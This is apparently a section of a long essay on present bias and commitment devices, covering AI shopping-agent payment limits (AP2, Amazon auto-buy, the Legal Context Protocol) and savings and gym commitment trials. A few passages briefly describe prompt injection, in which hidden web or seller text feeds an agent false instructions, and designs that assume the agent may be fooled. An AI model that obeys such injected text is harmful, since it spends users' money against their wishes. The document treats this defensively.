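These checks are strict because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent false instructions. Its security rules therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. An agent fooled by a fake review might still choose a bad pair of shoes, but it can't spend $2,000 on them. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the conditions can also ask the user to return and confirm the order themselves.

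A limit like this could also help the user on Thursday night if it stayed in place. Suppose they signed a mandate on the first of the month with a $100 limit for shoes. On Thursday the agent can't use it to buy the sneakers. But the user is awake and holding their phone, so the agent can draft a new mandate for $200 and they can sign it with the same fingerprint. Getting past the old limit takes about as much effort as approving an order, and the order is still worth +0.9.

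AP2 defines no payment condition that makes the user wait before signing a higher limit. Each condition applies only to the mandate that contains it, so it cannot restrict what the user signs next. The budget condition, for example, counts only money spent under one mandate. A user who signs three $200 mandates in an evening has authorized $600, and AP2 has no field for the combined total. The ceiling is therefore a hard limit on the agent but only a soft commitment for the user, who can sign another mandate.

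An app could build something firmer from AP2's execution date, which can include a "not before" date. The app could set this to the next evening whenever a user signs for more than their usual limit. At eleven on Thursday, the user would then be deciding about a purchase that goes through on Friday. If the pleasure also moves to Friday, the order is worth −2, like the delayed hour in the midnight example, and they don't sign. This works only if the app or the card issuer refuses a second mandate without the date. Such a rule is delayed loosening, and the section on gambling limits covers the evidence for it. The user could still type their card number into the shop's own website, which AP2 doesn't control.

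Khaama Press reports that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet will eventually be able to delegate purchases under conditions such as spending limits, product categories and time periods, with additional safeguards. Perez writes in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that the aim is to let people approve purchases in advance so that the agent can handle them more autonomously. A limit introduced for that purpose could make spending easier. With a ceiling of $100 per order, a user could buy a $95 item with one typed sentence and no approval screen. Whether the limit helps anyone spend less will depend on whether it caps total spending as well as single orders, and on how soon a user's increase to it takes effect.

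### Buying first and cancelling later

Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), will buy an item when its price falls to a target the customer has set. Amazon says the assistant uses the customer's default card and address, sends a notification, and lets them cancel within 24 hours at no charge. A request stays active for six months unless the customer withdraws it. The trade publication Modern Retail reports in its *Marketplace Briefing* that when it tried the feature, it had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" to confirm the price. The assistant then checks the price every 30 minutes.

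Suppose that on Thursday night the user tells the assistant to buy the sneakers if the price drops to $150. Three weeks later it does, at four in the morning. The assistant places the order, and the user sees the notification at breakfast. If the assistant has ordered the wrong size, the user can cancel, provided the notification or the order page clearly shows the size. They can also change their mind about wanting the shoes, and they are better placed to do so now than on Thursday because the pleasure of ordering has gone. Keeping the order means a later loss of 10, which counts as 5 today, so if cancelling takes effort worth 1, they should cancel.

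They may not do it right away, though. Cancelling is a small chore with its reward in the future, which is the kind of task that present-biased people put off. At breakfast the effort of cancelling counts as 1 if they do it now and as 0.5 if they leave it until evening, so they leave it. If they remember in the evening, they will still cancel, because an effort of 1 is less than a loss of 5. If they forget, the shoes ship. A cancellation window therefore gives people a calmer time to decide, but a person who does nothing has bought the shoes. (In some places the law also lets people return goods after delivery, which the section on waiting periods covers.)

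Amazon also offers a price alert, which notifies the customer when the item reaches the target price but doesn't order it. The message is much the same as with an automatic purchase, but if the customer does nothing, nothing is bought. The alert is clearly better for someone who has lost interest in the shoes. Someone who still finds them tempting gets a new offer at a reduced price, and ordering is an immediate pleasure again. If they had decided calmly at the start of the month that the shoes were worth $80 to them, an automatic purchase at $80 carries out that plan without another evening of temptation. So it matters a good deal when the customer gave the instruction, but the assistant treats it the same way whatever the hour.

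People can also forget what they have asked for. Modern Retail imagines shoppers who realize too late that they no longer want the garden tools they put on watch months earlier. Users of Slickdeals, a bargain-hunting forum, say customers can have up to 200 active requests, each for one unit of one item. If so, the cap limits the number of requests but not the amount spent. A customer with 200 requests averaging $30 would have agreed to spend up to $6,000, and a big sale could trigger many of them on the same day, leaving the customer one day to go through all the notifications.

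### Why people stop reading prompts

People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. Most of the good evidence for this effect, called habituation, comes from studies of computer security warnings in the decade before AI agents could make purchases.

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published the largest of the early field studies, *Alice in Warningland*, in 2013. It used data that the browsers Chrome and Firefox recorded in May and June of that year on more than 25 million warnings shown during normal browsing. Firefox users ignored 7.2 percent of warnings about malicious software and 9.1 percent of warnings about phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords). Chrome users ignored 23.2 and 18.0 percent, respectively. Warnings about a site's security certificate often appear because the site's owner made a harmless mistake, and users ignored them more often.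 The rate was 33.0 percent in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

Akhawe and Felt took the low figures as proof that warnings can work, contrary to a common belief at the time that nobody heeds them. Repetition is one likely reason for Chrome's high figure, since Firefox by default remembered sites the user had decided to trust and so showed fewer repeated warnings. But the two browsers also differed in design and users, and the study didn't assign people to them at random, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from habituation. Firefox also required more clicks to get past a certificate warning, and most people who started clicking through finished. This suggests that adding one more button may do little to stop a determined shopper.

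Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues looked for habituation more directly by showing people warnings in a brain scanner. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), they found that attention to warnings declined across a five-day working week but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones became much less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access. They heeded the warnings more consistently when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

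Unlike these warnings, a purchase prompt shows a different item and price each time, which helps. But the layout and gesture stay the same, so a user who approves forty grocery orders in a month can learn to scan their face before reading the total. A new colour scheme might slow this habit. It wouldn't prevent the regretted sneaker purchase, because the user pays full attention to the screen on Thursday night and approves the order anyway.

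Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of its permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 93 percent if only 7 percent of the requests were bad. But because refusals are rare, users can quickly get into the habit of approving. People who tire of the requests can also turn them off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the coding agent act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

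### Which orders should need approval

Users can catch more mistakes when an agent asks them to confirm fewer orders. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent places 100 orders a month and makes one expensive error. If it asks about all 100, the user may read only one prompt in five properly, and so has a 20 percent chance of noticing the error. If it asks only about the ten orders that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse, the user may read four in five. If 60 percent of expensive errors fall among those ten, the chance of catching one is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. At these reading rates, asking less often catches more expensive errors as long as more than a quarter of them fall among the orders the agent asks about.

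The Legal Context Protocol takes this approach. The American Arbitration Association launched it with Integra Ledger and other companies on June 24, 2026 (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). It gives sellers a standard way to publish their terms and keeps a record of what an agent accepted. Its *Buyer Policy*, an advisory part of the standard, describes the rules buyers can set for their agents. Suggested reasons to stop include a sum above a fixed cap, a first purchase from a seller, terms under an unfamiliar country's law, and anything else the agent marks as odd. The agent's signing process then halts until someone approves.

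A separate program makes this check before the agent can sign, using structured fields such as the amount and the country whose law applies. It doesn't read the free text of the seller's terms, where an attacker could hide instructions. As with AP2, the design assumes the agent may have been fooled.

For the sneakers, these rules help prevent mistakes but do very little for self-control. A sample policy for the protocol requires human approval above $10,000, which suits the businesses it is mainly for but is far too high to stop a pair of shoes. A household could choose $150 instead. The rule about new sellers would flag a purchase from an unfamiliar fraudulent site, but it wouldn't apply to the shop where the user overspends every month, because that shop isn't new to the agent. When a purchase does need approval, the person who approves it may be the one who wants the shoes. The policy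 also allows a supervisor agent with greater authority to approve it, in which case no human reconsiders the purchase. None of the settings the policy describes delays a change to the policy itself, so a user could raise their cap from $150 to $250 and go ahead with the purchase.

Price is only one measure of how much an order matters. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip over several charges without asking again or exceeding the budget. PYMNTS adds that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. An agent may therefore have more reason to ask for confirmation before buying a $400 nonrefundable ticket than a $700 coat that the user can return.

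AP2 doesn't currently define a condition for whether a purchase can be returned. An earlier version listed refundability among the things a user could specify in advance, but the current checkout conditions cover only the merchants and the items. Developers can define new conditions. The sample order for the sneakers already includes the shop's 30-day return policy, so a program could read the policy and ask for approval only when returns aren't possible.

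The content of a confirmation prompt matters as much as its timing. "You asked for a women's 9 and this is a men's 9" is more useful than "Approve $199 at this shop?" because it gives the user a possible reason to refuse instead of just repeating the request. For a holiday, a useful prompt might be "This fare can't be refunded". A prompt meant to help a present-biased user would have to include something like "On the 1st you set a limit of $100 for shoes", and even that may not be enough, since the user may remember the limit and want the sneakers anyway.

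### Whether shopping assistants raise spending

The best evidence that AI can increase what people buy comes from randomized experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, which Fang, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, the retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its service. In experiments involving millions of users, the researchers compared customers who got each change with customers who didn't. With prices held constant, sales rose by 0 to 16.3 percent, depending on the change, mainly because more of the people looking at products bought one.

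That doesn't show whether the extra purchases were impulsive. A shopper who buys a charger after learning that it fits their phone has lost nothing. Another shopper might have decided against a pair of sneakers while searching for their size, but buys them because the answer now comes in two seconds. Both purchases count as sales. The tools in the experiments helped a person shop, whereas an agent that pays by itself removes more steps.

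Amazon's own figures are much weaker evidence. Amazon says that customers who use its assistant are over 60 percent more likely to buy something on that shopping trip, but gives no study design. People who ask detailed questions about a blender are probably closer to buying one than people who are only browsing, so the figure would be high even if the assistant had no effect. Modern Retail reports that Amazon also told investors the assistant was on track to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. If so, people are buying more from Amazon, though some may be buying less elsewhere.

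Claims that these tools save money have a similar problem. Amazon says that customers who use automatic buying save 20 percent per purchase on average. But a customer who gets $100 shoes for $80 saves $20 only if they were going to buy the shoes anyway. If they would otherwise have forgotten about them, they have spent $80. ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* argues that price alerts can curb impulse buying. They may well do so when a person sets an alert instead of buying at once, because the alert adds a wait. But if the person would have closed the page and never returned, the alert reminds them to spend.

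There may not be enough purchases by AI agents yet to study the approval step well. DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents, according to Perez, although shopping has become a leading use of Meta's Muse app. A useful trial would randomly assign users to approve each order, set a spending limit they can raise immediately, or set a limit whose increases take effect only after a day. It would then count returns and ask people a month later which purchases they would make again, because a provider that measured only completed sales would count regretted purchases as successes.

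## Savings accounts that lock the money away

In the present-bias model, saving is like a chore because people go without first and get the reward later. In two randomized trials, rural banks on Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, let clients lock up their own money until Christmas, the start of school or the day they could afford a new roof. Offering the accounts raised average savings in both trials, but many clients made only one deposit.

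### The SEED account

The Green Bank of Caraga offered the first of these accounts, SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits), in 2003. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed and tested it, as they describe in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Clients chose a goal date or amount when they opened the account, and couldn't change the goal later or withdraw anything until they reached it. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. SEED paid 4 percent interest, the same as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only added benefit it offered.

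Of the 202 people who opened an account, 140 chose to lock their money until a set date and 62 until they had saved a set amount. The amount is the stricter condition because a client has to keep depositing to get any of the money back, while a client with a date gets it back on that date even if they stop depositing. A client could get around the amount condition by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, but Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did.

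SEED stopped clients from taking money out but didn't require them to put more in. To encourage deposits, the bank sold a box with a slot for coins and notes and kept the key. The box was a soft commitment, since a client could easily break it open, added to the hard commitment of the locked account. Of the 202 clients, 167 bought one. Only two signed up for automatic transfers from another account, which the section on retirement plans covers. Many said they didn't use their other accounts regularly enough.

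The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Marketers visited the SEED group at home or at work, talked about saving, helped each person write down a goal and then offered the account. A second group got the same visit without the offer, and a control group got no visit. The marketers offered the account to 710 people, and 28.4 percent accepted.

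People who accept a locked account may already be keener savers, so comparing them with those who refuse could overstate the account's effect. Ashraf and colleagues therefore compared everyone assigned to the SEED group, including those who refused, with the whole control group. This comparison gives the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of the offer on average savings. After six months it was 235 pesos, or 47 percent of the average balance before the trial. After twelve months it was 411 pesos (about $8), or roughly 80 percent of that balance.

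About a quarter of the people assigned to the SEED group opened an account. Assuming the offer had no effect on the others, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that it raised the savings of those who opened one by 1,715 pesos, about four times the average effect across the whole group. They also estimate that these people would have drawn their savings down by 674 pesos without the offer, so a good part of the gain was money they already had and would otherwise have spent.

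These averages are imprecise, and a few large savers can change them a lot. The 411-peso estimate has a standard error of 244, so the true effect could plausibly be zero. The share of people whose savings grew by more than 20 percent is a more reliable measure, and it was 10 percentage points higher in the SEED group than in the control group. The difference between the two groups' medians after a year was only 62 pesos.

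After twelve months, half of the SEED accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. By then 110 accounts had reached their goal date, and the owners of 109 left the money in for another term. All six clients who had reached a goal amount did the same, although some had enough to earn more interest elsewhere. These renewals are some evidence that clients liked the lock, but for a client with only 100 pesos in the account, withdrawing it may not have been worth the trip.

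Ashraf and colleagues asked whether the effect would fade over a longer period without constant reminders, but a one-year trial is too short to tell. Another bank repeated the result with new clients nine years later, in the trial described next.

### Instalments and a self-chosen penalty

The second trial tested an account that also pushed people to deposit. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) designed the account with 1st Valley Bank and recruited 913 people in low-income and middle-income areas. Most were women who managed the household budget, and all had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. A marketer helped each person write a savings plan with a purpose, an amount, a date and regular instalments. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, a little more than the median household earned in a week, and the median instalment was 150 pesos a week. Everyone could also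 have a free ordinary account with 100 pesos already in it.

Half of the sample then got an offer to make the instalments binding. Another quarter got an offer of an account with SEED's terms, which restricted only withdrawals, and the last quarter got no further offer.

According to John's 2015 draft of *When Commitment Fails*, a client who fell three instalments behind was in default. The bank then closed the account, gave a penalty from the savings to charity and returned the rest. Clients chose the penalty when they signed, but it had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for goals of 2,500 pesos or more. The opening deposit had to be at least that minimum, so the bank could always collect it.

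The bank waited a week after signing before collecting the opening deposit, because John wanted people to choose their contract when they didn't have to pay anything. Of the 159 who signed for the instalment account, 45 never made the deposit, so they backed out before they had any money to lose. This fits the present-bias model, which predicts that people will agree to a future payment and then balk when it comes due, although some may just have reconsidered.

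| | SEED | Withdrawal restriction only | Instalments with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Green Bank | 1st Valley Bank | 1st Valley Bank |
| Share who accepted | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| Average gain in savings from the offer | 411 pesos in 12 months | 148 pesos in about 4.5 months | 429 pesos in about 4.5 months |
| The same gain per month | 34 pesos | 33 pesos | 95 pesos |
| Accounts with no deposit after the first | 50% | 79% | 31% |

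The two withdrawal-restricted accounts produced almost identical monthly gains. The instalment account's gains were nearly three times as large, even though fewer people accepted it. Its larger opening deposit may explain some of the difference in uptake. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that supported the trial, reports in its summary *When Commitment Fails* that people who opened accounts gained 1,392 pesos with instalments and 303 without. People offered the instalment account were also more likely to pay for their planned expense without borrowing.

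Yet 63 of the 114 instalment clients, or 55 percent, defaulted. They lost between 150 and 300 pesos each, about a day's wage, and most had saved little or nothing. The high average comes from the other 51, who completed their plans.

A withdrawal restriction can also do harm, though less visibly. In John's trial, 39 clients chose a goal amount for the account without instalments. After six months, 35 of them still had money locked in it, an average of 141 pesos. Unless they started saving again, they would never get this money back, and after two years the bank would start deducting fees for inactive accounts from it.

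### A written goal without a lock

An account can instead carry only a label or a written goal, which is a soft commitment. The first trial roughly tested this with a group that wrote down goals but couldn't get SEED. Their savings grew by 124 pesos more than the control group's, which could be chance. But Ashraf and colleagues also couldn't reliably distinguish the SEED group's average gain from this group's. The lock's advantage appears only on measures that limit the influence of a few large savers. For example, the SEED group was 6.4 percentage points more likely than the goal-writing group to have increased its savings by over 20 percent.

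The second trial gives a clearer answer because everyone who wanted a written plan with dates and amounts had one. People in the control group, who had that plan and a free account, saved 27 pesos on average. John counted 582 people who had only the ordinary account because they were in the control group or had turned a commitment down. One of them reached their goal in it. Others may have reached theirs by saving at home, but with only the written plan, people put almost no money in the bank.

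The instalment account worked because missing a payment had a consequence. That may be why it did better than the withdrawal restriction, which penalized taking money out when most clients found it harder to put money in. A restriction in an assistant could have the same problem, since a block after 11 p.m. stops the user from chatting but doesn't make them go to bed.

### How a saver picks a penalty that is too small

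John uses a model to explain how someone can freely choose a penalty and still end up worse off. This example follows her model but uses invented numbers. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos in each of two months and wants a sewing machine that costs 1,400 and is worth 1,600 to her. She can buy it in the second month if she saves 400 in the first. In one month out of ten, illness or bad trade wipes out her income.

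She has a 90% chance of earning an income in the second month. If she does, the 400 pesos she saved let her buy a machine worth 1,600 pesos instead of other things worth 1,000, a gain of 600. If she earns nothing, she spends the 400. On average, saving 400 pesos now is worth 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 580 pesos later, so, looking ahead, she plans to save.

When the first month arrives, she could spend the 400 pesos today. With a β of 0.5, she values the later 580 at 290, so saving is worth 290 − 400 = −110 to her, and she spends the money. To get her to save, a contract would have to charge her an immediate penalty of at least 110 pesos for not saving.

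If she knows her β exactly, she signs a contract with a penalty of 110 and saves. She then pays the penalty only if she loses her first month's income and can't save, an expected loss of 0.1 × 110 = 11. Her expected gain from saving is 0.9 × (580 − 400) = 162, so the contract leaves her 151 pesos better off on average.

Now suppose she thinks her β is 0.6. She expects to value the 580 pesos at 348, so she thinks a penalty of only 52 pesos will be enough to make her save, and she sets it at 60 to be safe. When the first month comes, saving feels like a loss of 110 pesos and not saving costs only 60, so she spends the 400 and pays the penalty. She ends up 60 pesos worse off than she would have been without the contract.

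If she thought her β was 0.7, she would count the 580 as 406. Like the midnight user who expected to stop without help, she would not sign a contract, so she would pay no penalty. The contract harms people who know they need one but underestimate how strong it has to be.

She could choose a much larger penalty to be safe, but she would have to pay it whenever a bad month made saving impossible. If three months in ten were bad, someone who knew her β was 0.1 would need a penalty of 346 pesos. She would expect to lose 104 pesos and gain 98, so she would turn the contract down. The woman who believes her β is 0.6 would think a penalty of 76 pesos was enough, expect to lose 23 and sign. An offer like this can therefore appeal more to people who overestimate their β than to people who know it is low.

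The bank could set a minimum penalty. With the original one-in-ten risk, a minimum of 120 pesos would make the woman who chose 60 save, while a minimum of 100 would only raise her loss from 60 to 100. In John's trial, 80 percent of instalment clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, so some of them might have chosen an even lower one. An assistant that let users set their own penalty for staying on after eleven would have the same difficulty, since its designers couldn't observe how large a penalty each user needed.

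### Bad luck or a bad forecast

Clients could also have defaulted because something went wrong after they signed. John checked this against a later survey, in which people reported illnesses, lost jobs, floods and other emergencies. They had an average of 0.72 emergencies in six months, or 0.028 a week. If every emergency had caused a default, about 29 percent of clients on a twelve-week plan would have defaulted, roughly half the actual share.

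Bad luck explains the timing of the defaults even less well. Emergencies should be spread fairly evenly over the weeks, but 35 of the 63 clients who defaulted never made a second deposit. Emergencies would have had to be about twenty times as common as people reported to cause that many early defaults, and at that rate almost nobody could have finished a plan.

So many clients had probably misjudged something when they signed, though not necessarily their self-control. They might have been too hopeful about their income, or relatives might have objected to the plan. A persuasive marketer could also have talked people into contracts they didn't much want. John considers all of these explanations but prefers self-control because of her survey, which measured people's present bias and how strong they thought their temptations were.

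To measure the second, she asked people to imagine winning ten free restaurant evenings to use over two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year, and how many they would use if they gave in to temptation. Among present-biased people, those who reported a larger gap between the two numbers were less likely to sign up. If they did sign up, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The model predicts this pattern, but the trial had only 114 instalment clients, and an imaginary restaurant prize is an indirect measure of self-knowledge.

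### What larger stakes do

If commitments fail because the penalties are too weak, people with more to lose should keep them more often. John compares earlier trials, including one by Giné and colleagues in which Filipino smokers put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 percent of those offered the contract signed, and 66 percent of signers failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average. Those who passed had saved 1,080 pesos on average. The larger stake may have helped them quit, or people who were already managing to quit may have felt safe depositing more.

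In the most successful trial in the comparison, by Kaur and colleagues, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their earnings for the day if they missed a target. They chose it 36 percent of the time, and when they did, they met the target in 97.4 percent of cases. The employer fixed the size of the penalty, so workers couldn't pick one that was too weak. But they set their own targets and set them low, so the trial doesn't show how much of the success came from the penalty and how much from the low targets.

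A larger penalty also takes more from people who fail for a good reason. A data-entry worker risked half a day's pay on targets that could be reset, whereas a saver commits for months, and a child may fall ill in that time. So a large penalty probably suits a short, easily met commitment better than a long one.

### Who gained

In the SEED trial, the offer raised savings by an average of 676 pesos among clients who had made no transactions in the six months before the trial, but it had no apparent benefit for those who had been using their accounts. The difference is only weakly significant, but it makes sense, since people who already save regularly have less use for a lock. The largest gains were concentrated in relatively few accounts.

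Present bias helps explain who signed up for SEED, at least among women. Ashraf and colleagues asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first case but patient in the second were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. For men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that wives hold the money in most households in the region, so they have more chances to notice their own lapses.

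The survey answers were noisy, however. About 27.5 percent of people gave present-biased answers, but 19.8 percent showed the opposite pattern, which Ashraf and colleagues regard as mostly noise. The present-biased clients also didn't clearly gain more from the offer than anyone else. Their balances varied more, which could mean that some had enough self-knowledge to sign up but not enough to keep depositing. The section on gym contracts covers whether signing up is a sign of self-knowledge at all.

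Some clients may have wanted protection from other people. John found that people with more education, more caution about risk and more say in household decisions were more likely to take the account that restricted only withdrawals. She suggests that women may have used it to keep savings away from relatives. A lock helps someone in that position even if they have perfect self-control, so an increase in savings at the bank doesn't show whether clients wanted to guard against relatives or against their own temptation to spend.

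The clients who benefited in the instalment trial were the 51 who finished. They typically made about twelve deposits and reached goals of between 950 and 7,150 pesos. When the bank invited clients to order the account again, 33 of these 51 did so, compared with only 18 of the 63 who had defaulted. John treats the refusals as a cautious estimate of how many people had signed up by mistake. But 18 clients who had finished also refused, perhaps because they had no other large expense coming up, so the estimate is rough at best.

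Not everybody who defaulted was worse off. Eight clients made more than five deposits before they stopped, and they got their savings back minus the penalty. If they wouldn't have saved that money otherwise, the penalty may have been a fair price, and John notes that local moneylenders usually charge more in interest. The 35 clients who stopped after the opening deposit had no such savings to offset the penalty.

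Dupas and Robinson found a similar split in a Kenyan trial that John summarizes. Women who got accounts with withdrawal fees increased their daily business investment by 45 percent on average, but 43 percent of them never made another deposit after opening the account.

### Emergency exits that nobody used

Both banks let clients break the lock in an emergency, and nobody in either trial did so in the first six months. The second bank allowed the same exceptions as SEED, plus officially declared natural disasters, and clients who qualified could close the account without a penalty. The bank required a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof of a move, which probably helped keep clients from using the exceptions to get round the commitment.

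In the second trial, 45 percent of the people surveyed reported at least one emergency within six months. The exceptions didn't cover many of these, such as a lost job or a bad spell in business. Others may have involved too little money to be worth the paperwork. Half of the SEED accounts held 100 pesos, or about $2, and a local doctor's visit cost about $3.

A client with an instalment account had more reason to ask for an exception, because a valid excuse would have saved them at least 150 pesos. Illness is common, so some of the 63 who defaulted probably qualified but didn't know it, forgot to ask or didn't want to make another trip to the bank. The exceptions may still have reassured people enough to sign up, but neither trial tested this. Most accounts also held too little money for the trials to show how well these rules would protect someone who locked up several months' savings and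 then lost their job.

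## Contracts to go to the gym: who signs and who gains

The number of people who take up a company's commitment feature may not match the number who need help. In the savings trials, 55 percent of John's instalment clients defaulted and lost money on contracts they had chosen themselves. Five economists tested the link between take-up and need directly in an experiment at an American gym. They measured people's self-control problems, and how aware people were of those problems, separately from whether they signed a contract.

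*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 1,248 members of a fitness centre affiliated with a private university in the Midwest. On average, they were 34 years old and had visited the gym about seven times in the previous four weeks.

### Signing up to go more, and to go less

Each participant could choose $80 for certain, or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more than the certain one, so the main reason to take it is to push oneself to go. In Carrera and colleagues' October 2020 draft, 49 percent took it. In two of the three recruitment waves, participants also considered other thresholds, and 64 percent accepted the offer at 8 visits and 32 percent at 16.

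The condition also raised attendance, by 3.51 visits over the four weeks. The researchers had assigned it to some participants at random, whether or not they would have given up a guaranteed $80 for it. A study that stopped here would have found strong demand and a real change in behaviour, as many studies of commitment have.

But participants also got the opposite offer, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 12 times (or 8, or 16). Between 27 and 34 percent chose the conditional payment. Some might have had a reason to go less, such as a student who uses the gym to avoid working on a thesis. But that can't explain why about half of the people who signed to go more also signed to go less. If the two choices were unrelated, only about three in ten would have done so.

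The overlap appeared even at the same threshold, so people willing to stake $80 on reaching 12 visits were more likely than others to stake $80 on staying below 12. No self-control problem makes both of those contracts a good idea, though someone could sensibly choose two contracts with different thresholds if they wanted to go at least 8 times and at most 15.

The researchers found little sign that people chose as they did because they misread the offers or weren't paying attention. Only 3.5 percent failed an attention check, and 1.8 percent chose $0 over free money. About 95 percent answered two arithmetic questions correctly, well above the rate in the general population.

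The design may still have encouraged careless answers, because the computer picked only one of each participant's many choices to take effect. In the first wave, the chance that it would be a contract was below 1 percent. Participants also knew that larger sums were less likely to come up. People would probably think harder before locking up their own savings, but perhaps not before ticking a box on a settings page.

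### How a worthless contract finds takers

Carrera and colleagues' main explanation is noisy valuation, meaning that some people overestimate what a contract is worth to them and others underestimate it. Suppose a contract would leave each of 100 people $10 worse off. Fifty of them see this and refuse. The other fifty judge erratically. On any given offer, 25 of them overestimate the contract's value by $15 and 25 underestimate it by $15. The 25 who overestimate it think it is worth $5 to them, so they sign.

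If the same 100 people are then offered the opposite contract, which is just as bad for them, the erratic fifty again split by chance and 25 of them sign. About half of the people who signed the first contract also sign the second, compared with one in six of those who refused it. Nobody in this example has a self-control problem, and people underestimate a contract's value as often as they overestimate it. Each contract still attracts a quarter of the people, because overestimates lead some to sign, while underestimates only lead people to refuse a contract they should have refused anyway.

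If the researchers had asked these people to name a price and had allowed negative ones, the errors would have cancelled out. Fifty would have said −$10, 25 would have said +$5 and 25 would have said −$25, giving the correct average of −$10.

Social pressure can produce the same overlap. Some people like to say yes, or assume that a university wouldn't offer them something harmful. Users may well trust an assistant in the same way when it asks whether they'd like to set a limit.

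Most earlier research paid little attention to the possibility that people sign commitment contracts for reasons such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenter. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of who takes up these contracts, and only 17 mentioned any such reason. They also cite an experiment by Toussaert in which only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of self-control problems.

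### Wanting, expecting and doing

To find out who needed a commitment, the researchers had to know how often people wanted to go to the gym, how often they expected to go and how often they went. For someone with no present bias, all three numbers are the same. People are aware of any gap between how often they want to go and how often they expect to go, but not of any gap between their expected and actual attendance.

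Without payment, participants forecast an average of 11.5 visits, but their membership cards recorded 7.2. When offered $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 and made 13.3.

What people want is harder to measure, because anyone can say they would like to exercise more. The researchers inferred it from the value participants put on being paid to go to the gym. They described payments of $1 to $12 a visit, and for each one asked participants how often they would go and what fixed sum they would find just as good.

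Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym 8 times with no payment and 10 times if she is paid $1 a visit. She would collect $8 for visits she was going to make anyway. The two extra visits would earn her $2, but they are worth only about $1 to her after the effort they take. If she were content with how often she plans to go, she would therefore value the whole offer at about $9. If she would give up $12 for it, she values the extra push at $3. Carrera and colleagues call this $3 the behaviour change premium.

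On average, participants were willing to pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra gym visit they would make in the future, so they knew they had a self-control problem. But they underestimated it, since in the researchers' model the average β is 0.55 and the β people believed they had is 0.84.

People with a high premium were no more likely to sign a contract, though they should have been if signing showed self-knowledge. Uptake was also largely unrelated to estimates of people's true β. People who expected to go well over the required number of times without any incentive were almost as likely to sign as those who expected to fall short.

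The premium is a noisy measure for any one person, and noise can hide real relationships. But it was related to simpler signs of self-awareness in the expected direction, so it can't have been pure noise. Earlier studies also disagree about a link. Among those that Carrera and colleagues cite, measured impatience went with more demand for commitment in three, including the SEED trial, and with less in two, including John's.

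### What happened when people learned they were too optimistic

The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to receive information about themselves before answering any questions. In the first wave, this was just a graph of their weekly visits over the past 20 weeks, and it had no effect on their forecasts.

In later waves, participants also had to estimate their average from the graph, and they learned that people in the previous wave had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This made forecasts more realistic. The β that people believed they had fell from 0.86 to 0.78. (A dashboard that only charts someone's past use of an assistant is close to the first version, so it may do little to correct their expectations.)

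The better-informed participants were willing to pay more for an incentive to exercise, but they were less likely to sign a contract to go to the gym more often. These results are consistent, because someone who expects to fail also expects to pay the penalty.

In a simple example, a planned gym visit brings $10 of health benefits later, and a contract charges the person $5 later for skipping it. The effort of going is equivalent to losing $4 on three days in ten, $8.50 on six, and $20 on one, when the person is ill or the car won't start. With or without the contract, everyone goes on the three easy days and nobody goes on the worst day, so the contract can help only on the six ordinary days.

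A man who thinks his β is 0.8 expects to skip the gym on an ordinary day, because he will value the $10 at $8. With the contract he has $15 at stake, which he will value at $12, so he expects to go and gain $1.50. Over ten planned visits he expects to gain $9 on the ordinary days and lose $5 on the one bad day, so he signs.

Then he learns that his β is really 0.5. On an ordinary day he will value the $15 at only $7.50, stay at home and pay the penalty. He now expects to do this on seven days out of ten and lose $35, so he refuses the contract. A payment of $5 for each visit would be no stronger an incentive, but he could never lose money on it, so it makes sense that he would want the payment and refuse the penalty.

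The model implies that when effort varies enough from day to day, the people who think they are most present-biased should find penalty contracts least attractive. High uptake could then reflect optimism rather than self-knowledge.

### More visits, less surplus

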